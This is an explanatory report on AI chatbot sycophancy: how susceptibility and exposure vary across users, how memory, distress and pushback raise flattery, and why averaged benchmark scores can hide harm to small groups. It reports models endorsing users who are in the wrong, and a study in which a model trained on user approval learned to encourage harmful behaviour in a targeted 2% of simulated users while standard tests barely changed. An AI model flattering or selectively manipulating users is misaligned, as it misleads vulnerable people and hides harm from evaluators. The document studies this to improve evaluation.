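The rates are also uncertain. They are per conversation rather than per person, and one person may have had many conversations. The researchers probably missed some actual harm, because a user who sends a message written by Claude and regrets it the next day may never mention it in the chat. Other chatbots may be more or less sycophantic than Claude was in the week studied.

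### A few vulnerable people or many ordinary ones?

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users thought that isolated people, people with mental health problems and people without supportive friends were the most likely to become dependent on ChatGPT's validation. One user with anxiety said that asking for statistics about illnesses, and receiving them without question, made the anxiety worse.

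Others in these groups said they sought out affirmation and found it helpful, especially when dealing with trauma or long-term isolation, so Noshin and colleagues argue against removing it entirely. These accounts show what people worry about and value, but the researchers found them by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they would rarely include people who had never noticed it. Someone in a delusional spiral may be the least likely to complain that the chatbot agrees too much.

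The opposing view is that sycophancy matters mainly because it affects so many ordinary people. Cheng and colleagues found effects on ordinary adults even in mild conflicts. An unnecessary quarrel with a sister does much less harm than a psychotic episode, but far more people have quarrels.

These views are compatible. Suppose 300,000 people use a chatbot and one in 300 is highly vulnerable. If sycophancy seriously harms 2% of the vulnerable users and 0.01% of the others, the vulnerable users face 200 times the risk. But only 20 of the serious cases would be among the 1,000 vulnerable users, and about 30 would be among the other 299,000. A doctor would be right to worry most about a vulnerable patient, but a company that protected only vulnerable users would miss about 30 of the 50 serious cases.

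People who are equally susceptible can still face different risks. In a hypothetical example, people rate their belief in a conspiracy from 0 to 10, and anyone who reaches 8 acts on it. A month of sycophantic conversations raises everyone's rating by 1. Someone who starts at 2 moves to 3 and carries on as before, but someone who starts at 7.5 moves to 8.5, confronts their employer and loses their job. An experiment would correctly find that sycophancy had influenced both people's beliefs equally.

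People can also move between the two groups. Much of what Sharma and colleagues count as vulnerability can happen to anyone. For example, a man with no history of mental illness may be highly vulnerable in the months after his wife's death.

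## Do some users receive more sycophancy than others?

Some people receive much more sycophancy than others, so two equally susceptible people can end up with quite different beliefs. Suppose a sycophantic reply would shift Priya's and Joe's beliefs by the same amount. If Priya asks a chatbot about her marriage every night and Joe asks about spreadsheets, Priya will probably receive more sycophancy, and her beliefs will shift more.

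The evidence on exposure to sycophancy is better than the evidence on susceptibility, because researchers can measure how often a chatbot is sycophantic from its replies alone. Exposure varies partly because users choose different chatbots, raise different topics and argue in different ways. It also varies because a chatbot adapts to what it has stored or inferred about a user.

### Choosing a sycophantic AI

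Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people choose among three AIs, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was objective.

The preference did not vary significantly with the topic or with which AI people tried first. The experiment shows how common the preference is, but the main text does not break it down by loneliness, personality or any other trait.

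Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who sought out affirmation while dealing with trauma or isolation, and some defended it as a legitimate therapeutic technique. However, in interviews and focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, some participants objected to "glazing", slang for flattery. They still found it appealing, and correcting the chatbot took the most effort when they were distressed. The same person may therefore receive more sycophancy when distressed.

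### Topics and pressure from users

The best figures on everyday exposure come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which used a random sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, Anthropic found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier labelled 9% of these as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

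Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

Users also pushed back against Claude more often in relationship conversations (21%, compared with an average of 15% on other topics). Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Part of that gap comes from how Anthropic defined sycophancy. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only when a user pushes back.

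Pushback also explains little of the difference between topics. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the rate of sycophancy, its presence in an extra 6% of conversations would raise the average by only about half a point. The gap between relationship conversations and the overall average was 16 points. The topic itself, or the one-sided stories people tell about it, probably matters more than pushback.

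Exposure can also grow during a conversation. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. Most commonly, users sought validation and built on it, and the distortion usually became more extreme as they continued. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in controlled tests, which sent 2,400 researcher-written requests for romantic advice to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models increasingly accepted the user's account and moral position in later turns, although the increase in moral approval was much smaller for Gemini. Users who discuss the same quarrel at length will therefore tend to receive more sycophancy than those who ask a single question.

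According to *SyPS* (2026), earlier research suggests that models are more sycophantic when users make statements, express certainty or write in the first person. A confident person might therefore invite more agreement, without meaning to, than a hesitant person with the same opinion.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that models were much more sycophantic toward users who seemed less open to disagreement. They tested 14 models on 3,298 invented messages, each of which contained a claim the user might be wrong about and signalled how open the user was to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least open messages and 14.0% of the most open ones.

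The messages also differed in other ways, and the automatic grader had access to the openness labels, which may have affected its judgements. But if the difference is real, the people who most need to hear an objection are less likely to get one.

### Memory and stored profiles

Many chatbots store notes about their users and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

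Each model answered with no background information, with a student's conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model extracted from that history. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic without background information and how many percentage points each kind of information added.

| Model | No background | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
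| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A memory profile raised Gemini's sycophancy rate from 30% to about 75%, but the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for part of the increase. Some of the effect of conversation history also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length made Gemini 9 points more sycophantic and Llama 15 points more.

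*Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three memory systems with five models, also found that memory systems increase sycophancy more than an ordinary chat history does. Much of the increase came from extracting the memories. Perhaps a short note such as "values independence" stands out more than the same information scattered through a hundred messages about homework.

Stored information about a user can make a model more sycophantic even if the user doesn't mention it in the current conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) combined open-ended questions with memories of a user's false beliefs, identity or claimed expertise. Models repeated the user's mistaken views without any pressure to do so. A chatbot might correct someone less often because they told it months ago that they were an expert.

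Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a larger set of models and found a smaller average effect. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no background information.

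In these tests, sycophancy depended more on the chatbot than on the information it was given about the user. When the models were given no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Two similar people could therefore encounter very different amounts of sycophancy if they use different models. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

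Personal information about a user does not always make a model defer to them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of users. This generally made the models more emotionally validating. But when users asked for personal advice, the models became more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In moral disputes from Reddit, the descriptions did not significantly change whether models accepted the user's framing or held the user responsible.

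When models acted as peers in a debate, however, the descriptions made them more open to the user's position. In ten-round debates, which the researchers ran with only one model, the model abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. So a chatbot that remembers someone might give them better advice about a job but still give in more easily when they argue with it about politics.

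### Identity and emotion

There is little evidence that age or gender alone makes much difference to how sycophantic a chatbot is. Kelley and Riedl found that demographic information alone did not explain their results. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by the students' gender or political views, although with only 38 students they could have missed moderate ones.

Whether a model can infer a user's opinions seems to matter more. Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate explanations of political issues, such as immigration and taxes. The explanations matched the students' views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, when a model had correctly inferred those views from their earlier conversations. When the model could not infer their views, the conversation history made no significant difference.

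In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with user profiles that included age, gender, health, emotions and preferences. When given a profile, 11 models lost more than half their score for resisting sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9 out of 100. The score measures how far a reply moves towards the user's preferences compared with a general reply, so it may count some changes that a user would reasonably want as sycophancy.

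Wang and colleagues tested whether particular kinds of people received more sycophancy by repeating 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies under 20 personalisation conditions. Only 5.5% of cases were specific to one profile, while 57.8% reflected a general tendency. But when the researchers reversed a user's stated preference, 94.8% of the replies switched sides too. This suggests that many users receive similar amounts of sycophancy, but in favour of opposite opinions.

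Lonely or distressed users may receive more sycophancy than others. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models posts from two Reddit forums, one about personal disputes and one about unpopular opinions, presenting each post as either the user's own or someone else's. The models judged the same content more favourably or less directly when it was the user's own. Adding information about the user's emotions widened the gap, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

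The models often became evasive rather than openly agreeing. Evasion may not protect a lonely user much, because people can take even a neutral reply as approval.

Models may soften their replies because of what they assume users want. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that when models described their assumptions about users in data for testing social sycophancy, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". If these assumptions influence replies, someone who sounds unhappy could get reassurance when they wanted an honest opinion.

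### Learning from users' approval

Training could make chatbots treat users differently if developers reward replies that users approve of. Suppose 100 users each tell a chatbot about a harmful plan, and 98 give a thumbs-up only to an honest warning while two give one only to encouragement. A model that warns everyone gets 98 thumbs-ups, but one that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100 by encouraging only the two who want it. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for identifying those two users.

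Training on paid raters' feedback creates less incentive to tailor replies to each person, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply and can learn only what raters like on average. A user's messages, by contrast, contain many clues about what that user will approve of.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, language models playing people. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these users' approval. In conversations resembling therapy, most users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the model supported harmful behaviour. The researchers gave those few backgrounds implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

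Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible. Scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed.

The experiment showed that training on approval can produce unequal treatment, but it did not measure how often this happens. The researchers chose which simulated users would reward harmful advice, and real users may not fall into such distinct groups.

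Later research on real feedback supports parts of the argument. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. But the study did not show that vulnerable users gave the extra approval, and the feedback came only from people who chose to give it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements that developers can use for training, in which people had compared replies and picked the one they preferred. They chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, which sampled people from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims.

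The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed less open to disagreement. A model trained on such data might learn to agree more with those users, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

Training can also reduce these differences. Anthropic created artificial conversations in which people pushed back on relationship advice, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. In tests based on conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics. Anthropic changed other parts of the training too, so the artificial conversations may not explain all of the improvement.

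### When exposure and susceptibility go together

Sycophancy does more harm overall if the people who receive the most are also the most susceptible. If each sycophantic reply adds the same amount to a person's beliefs, then:

average shift = average exposure × average susceptibility + covariance of exposure and susceptibility

The covariance is positive if more susceptible people tend to receive more sycophancy, negative if they tend to receive less, and zero if neither. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, half might receive ten sycophantic replies a month and the other half two. The more susceptible half of the group might move by 0.03 points per reply, and the rest by 0.01. The table shows the monthly result, depending on who receives the ten replies.

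| Who receives ten replies | Average shift (points) | People who move by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| The more susceptible half | 0.16 | 500 |
| An even mix | 0.12 | 250 |
| The less susceptible half | 0.08 | 0 |

The chatbot sends 6,000 sycophantic replies in every case, but the average shift is twice as large when most of them go to susceptible people as when most go to the others. If a shift of 0.3 points is enough to make someone act on a bad idea, the difference in harm could be even larger. Real effects may not add up so simply, since people's certainty did not rise from session to session in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

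Lonely people may both receive more sycophancy and be more susceptible to it. Models soften their judgements more for users who say they are lonely, but no one has tested whether lonely people are also more susceptible. The same pattern may hold for people who are enthusiastic about AI. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people with more positive attitudes towards AI seemed easier to influence, and they may also use chatbots more.

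Other traits could increase the sycophancy a person receives but reduce its effect. People who resist disagreement may receive more sycophancy, but someone who is already certain has little room to become more so. A chatbot's agreement might influence an undecided person more, even if that person receives less of it.

Exposure and susceptibility could also rise together in one person. After a breakup, someone may talk to a chatbot about the relationship for hours, mention feeling lonely and stop correcting its flattery, all of which could increase exposure. If distress also makes them easier to persuade, they would receive more sycophancy when it affects them most.

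None of these studies measured exposure and susceptibility in the same people. Researchers could ask regular chatbot users to share several months of conversations, then randomly assign them to a sycophantic or a neutral AI in an experiment. The conversations would show how much sycophancy each person normally receives, and the experiment would show whether those who receive the most are also the most influenced by it.

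## What does a sycophancy score averaged over generic users hide?

A sycophancy score averaged over generic users can hide a small group that a model flatters far more than everyone else. It also doesn't measure how strongly flattery affects different people or how much harm follows. Two models with the same score can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a test that leaves out the group most at risk can rank the more harmful model as the better one.

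### The action endorsement rate

As well as running experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirm what users have done or plan to do. They call their measure the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action ÷ replies that explicitly affirm or reject it

A language model classified the replies. The table shows the average results for three sets of prompts.

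| Prompts | Number | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | 47% | no comparison |

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts on which the community had ruled against the writer. The 51% is therefore the rate at which models side with people who are probably in the wrong, not the rate at which ordinary users receive sycophantic replies.

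For the other two sets, the rate also leaves out replies that neither affirm nor reject the action. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a rate of 47% means it explicitly affirmed about 10% of all 6,560. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when they count implicit affirmation too. But leaving out evasive replies could matter when comparing groups of users. Li and colleagues found that models often become evasive with people who sound lonely or distressed. The calculation would exclude those replies, so the rate might hardly change.

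### ELEPHANT

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, introduce a benchmark for subtler behaviour. It measures whether a reply validates the user's feelings or perspective, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing without question. Each of these has its own score:

score = average over all prompts of (model's result − human result)

Each reply counts as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. On the same 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user 72% of the time and humans 22%, and the difference gives a score of 0.50. Models also more often avoided clear guidance (84% compared with 21% for humans) and accepted the user's framing (88% compared with 60%).

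An average sycophancy score gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose two of 100 prompts come from people in a mental health crisis, and a new version of a model validates both when the old version validated neither. The score rises by only 0.02, however dangerous those two replies are.

The researchers also tested 3,777 statements containing a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". They had no human replies to these, so they set the human rate of failing to challenge the assumption at 0.5. Models failed to challenge it 86% of the time, so their score was 0.86 minus 0.5, or 0.36. If the ideal were to challenge every assumption, the comparison rate would be 0 and the score would be 0.86. The right standard probably varies from person to person. The belief that a partner doesn't care may be mistaken if the person has depression but correct if the partner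 is cruel. The researchers acknowledge that validation can comfort some people and mislead others, but the score applies one standard to everyone.

ELEPHANT's fourth measure uses 1,591 disputes, each told from both sides. The Reddit community had judged the original writer not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of disputes. This is good evidence of sycophancy, because a model with a consistent moral view, even an unusual one, would not clear both sides.

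### Tests that push back

Other tests measure whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects. Naveed and Fain used several of them to check the four versions of their AI before testing it on people. In one, called "Are You Sure", the model answers a question and the user then challenges it. In another, the user repeatedly argues for a different answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. Under this pressure, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the version instructed to put accuracy first and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

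The table shows how little these tests specify about the user.

| Test | Who "the user" is |
|---|---|
| Action endorsement rate | Someone asking for advice or describing their own actions, often a Reddit user |
| ELEPHANT's two-sided disputes | A Reddit user, and an opponent whose account GPT-4o wrote |
| Are You Sure | Someone who doubts the model's answer |
| TruthfulQA with pressure | Someone who keeps arguing for another answer |
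| Feedback | Someone who says they like, dislike, wrote or did not write a piece of work |

The people in the first two rows are not entirely generic, since many mention an age, a marriage or a baby. But the researchers did not choose the prompts to represent particular groups, and their main results compare models and sets of prompts rather than kinds of people. Someone who asks strangers on Reddit whether they behaved badly may also be more open to criticism than someone who would never ask.

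The pushback tests include little about the user beyond an objection. If a confused pupil and an overconfident surgeon typed the same words, the tests would not distinguish between them.

Even for a generic user, the ranking of models depends on the kind of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Someone who mostly argues about facts could therefore need a different ranking from someone who mostly asks about their marriage.

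Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers and found only one that dealt with implicit deference to a user's abilities or character. A model might, for example, lower its standards because it assumes the user is a beginner. Researchers would struggle to detect this with a generic user because they need to know what the model has assumed about the person.

Researchers commonly send prompts through an API, a connection meant for software developers, whereas most people use a website or phone app that may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two routes using prompts from ELEPHANT and found that they differ in social sycophancy. A score from one route may therefore be wrong for people who use the other.

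### What developers report

AI companies publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release new models. Recent reports consider some groups separately, but seem to treat sycophancy mainly as a property of the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, but its table of contents lists none on sycophancy by type of user. In a June report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, while excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. These overall results don't show whether flattery fell for the people who had been receiving too much, or whether the extra discouragement went to people who needed support.

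OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra singles out one group, users under 18, and reports that the model applies age-appropriate safety boundaries more consistently for them. But a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous topic with a teenager can still be sycophantic, for example by telling the teenager that every quarrel is someone else's fault.

The closest thing to a breakdown by type of user compares free and paying users. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists preliminary figures for GPT-5 in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures have the advantage of coming from real use rather than invented prompts, but they give only the changes, so they do not show which group received more sycophancy before or after. Paying for a chatbot is also a poor guide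 to whether someone is lonely, unwell or easily influenced.

According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic's automated audit gives behaviour such as sycophancy a single score from 1 to 10 that reflects both how often it happens and how severe it is. A middling score could therefore mean either frequent mild flattery or occasional agreement with a delusion.

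Developers sometimes separate their results by situation. Anthropic divides its test messages about suicide and self-harm into clear risk, harmless and ambiguous. This is useful, but it classifies people by what one message reveals, so a person in crisis who asks a question about work would count as an ordinary user.

### From a score to expected harm

To compare the harm that models do, we need to know who receives the sycophancy and what happens to them. If every user belongs to exactly one group, then:

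expected harm = sum over groups of (share of users × rate of sycophancy × effect × cost of the effect)

A group's share is the fraction of users who belong to it, such as the 2% who might be grieving a death. The rate is the fraction of the model's replies to the group that are sycophantic. The effect, or the group's average susceptibility, is how much one sycophantic reply changes its members' beliefs or behaviour. The harm, or the group's vulnerability, is how much damage each unit of that change does.

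The result is the expected harm per reply if everyone receives the same number of replies. If bereaved people talk to the chatbot three times as much as others, the calculation should use their share of all replies instead of their share of users. The harm for each group is also an average over people in quite different positions. Some, like the conspiracy believer in the earlier example, are already close to acting.

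Researchers can measure how often a model is sycophantic, but they have little evidence on how the effect differs between groups of users. The resulting harm is even less certain, because estimating it requires following people after the conversation and deciding how to compare a broken friendship with a missed dose of medicine. Nobody can yet calculate a realistic total for the harm caused by an actual model.

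The formula still helps show what people assume when they rely on an ordinary score. A benchmark estimates the rate, averaged over whatever mix of people its prompts represent. People who treat the lower-scoring model as less harmful assume that this mix resembles the model's users and that differences in effect and cost don't matter.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A is sycophantic in 10% of its replies to each user, while model B is slightly less sycophantic to most users but extremely sycophantic to a small group.

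| Users | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Average over all users | 100% | 10% | 9.99% |

Model B's average is 0.02 × 88% + 0.98 × 8.4%, or almost exactly 10%. A benchmark with no users from the small group would score A at 10% and B at 8.4%, and rank B higher. A developer who replaced A with B could then report a 16% drop in sycophancy, although the small group would be receiving nearly nine times as much of it as before.

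Including the right proportion of these users would correct the average but still not reveal the problem. In a test with 1,000 users, 20 would belong to the small group. If each user received one reply, A would be sycophantic to about two of them and B to about 18. Both models would be sycophantic to about 100 users in total, so the totals would not show this difference.

The numbers are invented and deliberately extreme, but the pattern is possible. Williams and colleagues showed this with a model that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in just 2% of its simulated users.

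The harm each model does depends on the other two terms, the effect and the cost. The next table sets both at 1 for everyone outside the small group, so a sycophantic reply to one of them does one unit of harm. It shows the harm per 1,000 replies when the small group's values differ.

| Effect in the small group | Cost in the small group | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
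| 2 | 1 | 102 | 118 |
| 1 | 10 | 118 | 258 |
| 2 | 10 | 138 | 434 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 108 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99 | 91 |

If people in the small group are twice as susceptible as others and each change harms them ten times as much, B does more than three times as much harm as A. B also does more harm than A if they are half as susceptible as others but ten times as vulnerable. They would then resemble Dana from the first section, who is hard to influence but has a lot to lose.

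In the last row, B does slightly less harm than A. The small group there might be people who enjoy flattery but rarely act on it. So even a large difference in how a model treats groups does not prove that the model is more harmful overall, but the difference can still be unfair. In that row, the small group makes up 2% of users but suffers about 10% of the harm from B.

### The same reply to different people

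The two models differ in how they treat people, but identical replies can also carry different risks for different users. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* with advice on health and personal finance. They wrote 48 questions, based on Reddit posts, that almost anyone could ask. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without any information about the user.

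The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for particular clients.

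| Who the judge was told the user was | Approximate safety rating |
|---|---|
| A generic user | 5 |
| A client with low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| A client with medium vulnerability | 4 for health, 5 for finance |
| A client with high vulnerability | 3 |

The answers were the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from what the judge knew about the user. Suppose someone asks how to pay off a debt quickly, and the chatbot suggests putting all spare money towards it. That may be sensible for a person with a steady salary, but a person with a chronic illness and no savings who follows it could be unable to pay for their next prescription.

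Real users may partly avoid this problem by mentioning their circumstances. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than the ratings the judge gave without knowing the client's circumstances. The ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were mostly the same, which suggests that people have a fair idea of what an adviser needs to know. But people may not type what they say they would mention.

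The study is about the safety of advice and did not test sycophancy. Kempermann and colleagues list sycophancy among the "universal" risks that apply to all users, rather than the risks that depend on a person's circumstances. That distinction is hard to maintain because, although any user can receive a sycophantic reply, agreeing with a plan to stop treatment is much more dangerous for some people than for others. The study's method could be applied to sycophantic replies with little change.

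The ratings are also a language model's estimates, and no one followed real people to see whether the advice harmed them. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions on trial examples but did not check its ratings against experts' ratings on a large scale. They are somewhat reassured by a similar pattern across all three models and both subjects. But the same judge rated every answer, so if it tended to mark answers down whenever a profile mentioned debt or illness, it would have done so throughout. Some drop was also likely from the start, because the judge had to consider the severity of any harm, and the professionals had designed the vulnerable clients to be at greater risk.

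The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its size. The same advice can almost certainly be riskier for a poor, isolated and ill person. The estimated difference of two points out of seven is much less certain, and it can't be converted into an amount of harm for the formula.

### When an average is enough

A single average describes everyone's risk reasonably well if a model treats different users similarly, its sycophancy affects them similarly, and the resulting harm is similar. This may be roughly true for a mistake about the capital of France but is unlikely to be true for a question about medication.

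Ranking models by harm requires less information than estimating the harm itself. If each model is equally sycophantic to every group, the one with the lower score does less harm, even if some groups are far more vulnerable than others. Halving the rate for everyone halves the harm in each group. If models do treat groups differently, the average still ranks them correctly as long as a sycophantic response does the same average harm in every group and the test includes groups in the same proportions as real use. The average can mislead when a model is unusually sycophantic or blunt to people whom sycophancy harms much more or less than others.

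An average is more likely to mislead for some traits than for others. An average over men and women may be a fair guide to how a model treats both. Distress is more worrying, because distressed people may receive more sycophancy and have more to lose from bad advice. An average could therefore underestimate the harm to them even if they were no more susceptible than anyone else.

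## How should evaluations take differences between users into account?

A stratified evaluation samples defined groups of users separately and reports results for each. For sycophancy, the best candidates are groups that receive more of it or could be harmed more by it, such as people in acute distress. Of the three psychological traits, only loneliness currently qualifies. Tests with fixed prompts can show how a chatbot treats these groups, but only experiments with real people can show how much its replies change their beliefs.

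### Which differences to include

The expected-harm formula multiplies how often a group receives sycophancy, how strongly the sycophancy affects them and how harmful the resulting change is. Evaluations should report a group's results separately if there is evidence that any of these is unusually high for that group. The table applies this standard to the main candidates.

| Difference between users | Larger effect? | More sycophancy received? | Worse consequences? |
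|---|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | Untested | Probably | Yes |
| Resistance to disagreement | Untested | Yes, in tests with invented messages | Unknown |
| Being under 18 | Untested | Unknown | Probably |
| Loneliness | Untested | Probably, if the user mentions it | Plausibly |
| Positive attitude towards AI | Some evidence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dispositional anthropomorphism | Untested | Unknown | Unknown |
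| Need for cognition | Untested for flattery | Perhaps less, through using AI less | Unknown |

The first four belong in a routine evaluation. Loneliness is there because models judge users more gently when they mention it.

The case for measuring anthropomorphism is weaker. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which examines why people respond differently to chatbots, cites evidence that people who anthropomorphise more feel more socially connected after talking to one, but this doesn't show that they are more likely to believe it. The case for measuring need for cognition is the weakest of the three. Both traits are still worth measuring in experiments with people, where a short questionnaire is easy to add.

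Evaluations should also consider whether a trait shows in conversation. A chatbot can respond differently to lonely people only if they mention their loneliness or write in a way that suggests it, and it doesn't have access to anyone's IDAQ score. Testing the chatbot can therefore show whether some users get more sycophantic replies than others, but finding out whether a hidden trait changes how people respond to the same reply requires an experiment with people.

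### Fixed prompts with context

The simplest way to represent different users is to write a question once and add different facts about the person asking. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother over a loan. One version of the prompt describes only the quarrel, a second adds that he has felt lonely for months, and a third adds instead that he has just moved house. If the chatbot sides with him more often in the second version than in the first, the cause could be the loneliness or just the extra personal detail. The version about moving house helps tell these apart.

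Every version contains the same quarrel, so differences between quarrels cannot distort the comparison. Kempermann and colleagues used a similar method to study the safety of advice, adding facts to fixed questions. When testing for sycophancy, reviewers should also decide what each version of the user needs to hear. A distressed man may need a gentler reply, which is not sycophantic in itself.

Researchers may write the lonely man as a stereotype, though. Using messages from real users who have agreed to share them would help with this. A single prompt also can't show what happens over a long conversation, so researchers often use simulated users.

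### Do simulated users behave like real people?

Simulated users, which are language models playing people, can hold thousands of conversations cheaply, and no one is harmed if the chatbot encourages a delusion. Recent studies suggest that they can reproduce some averages fairly well but are poor at imitating particular people or the differences between groups.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 from personality tests. They compared these "digital twins" with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twin and person was only 0.20. Twins that received only 14 demographic facts reached 0.145, so hundreds of extra answers added little. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes.

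People's answers are partly random, which limits how well anything could predict them. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) estimated that limit using a survey that asked people the same questions twice. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable. Most of this stable variation came from how people responded to particular questions, rather than from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Training two models on human answers made them worse at recovering it. This is a serious problem for studying sycophancy, because researchers need to know how someone responds to flattery in particular.

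Simulated groups can also differ too much from one another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared large surveys with the answers of four models instructed to play people with various demographic profiles. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and in at least half of the comparisons, the wrong group had the most extreme simulated attitude. More capable models were no better.

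These studies mostly used demographic details or whole survey records, so they don't directly show how well a model would simulate a lonely person. But if a model portrays lonely people as craving approval, its simulated lonely users will welcome flattery, and a researcher could mistake that portrayal for a finding about real people.

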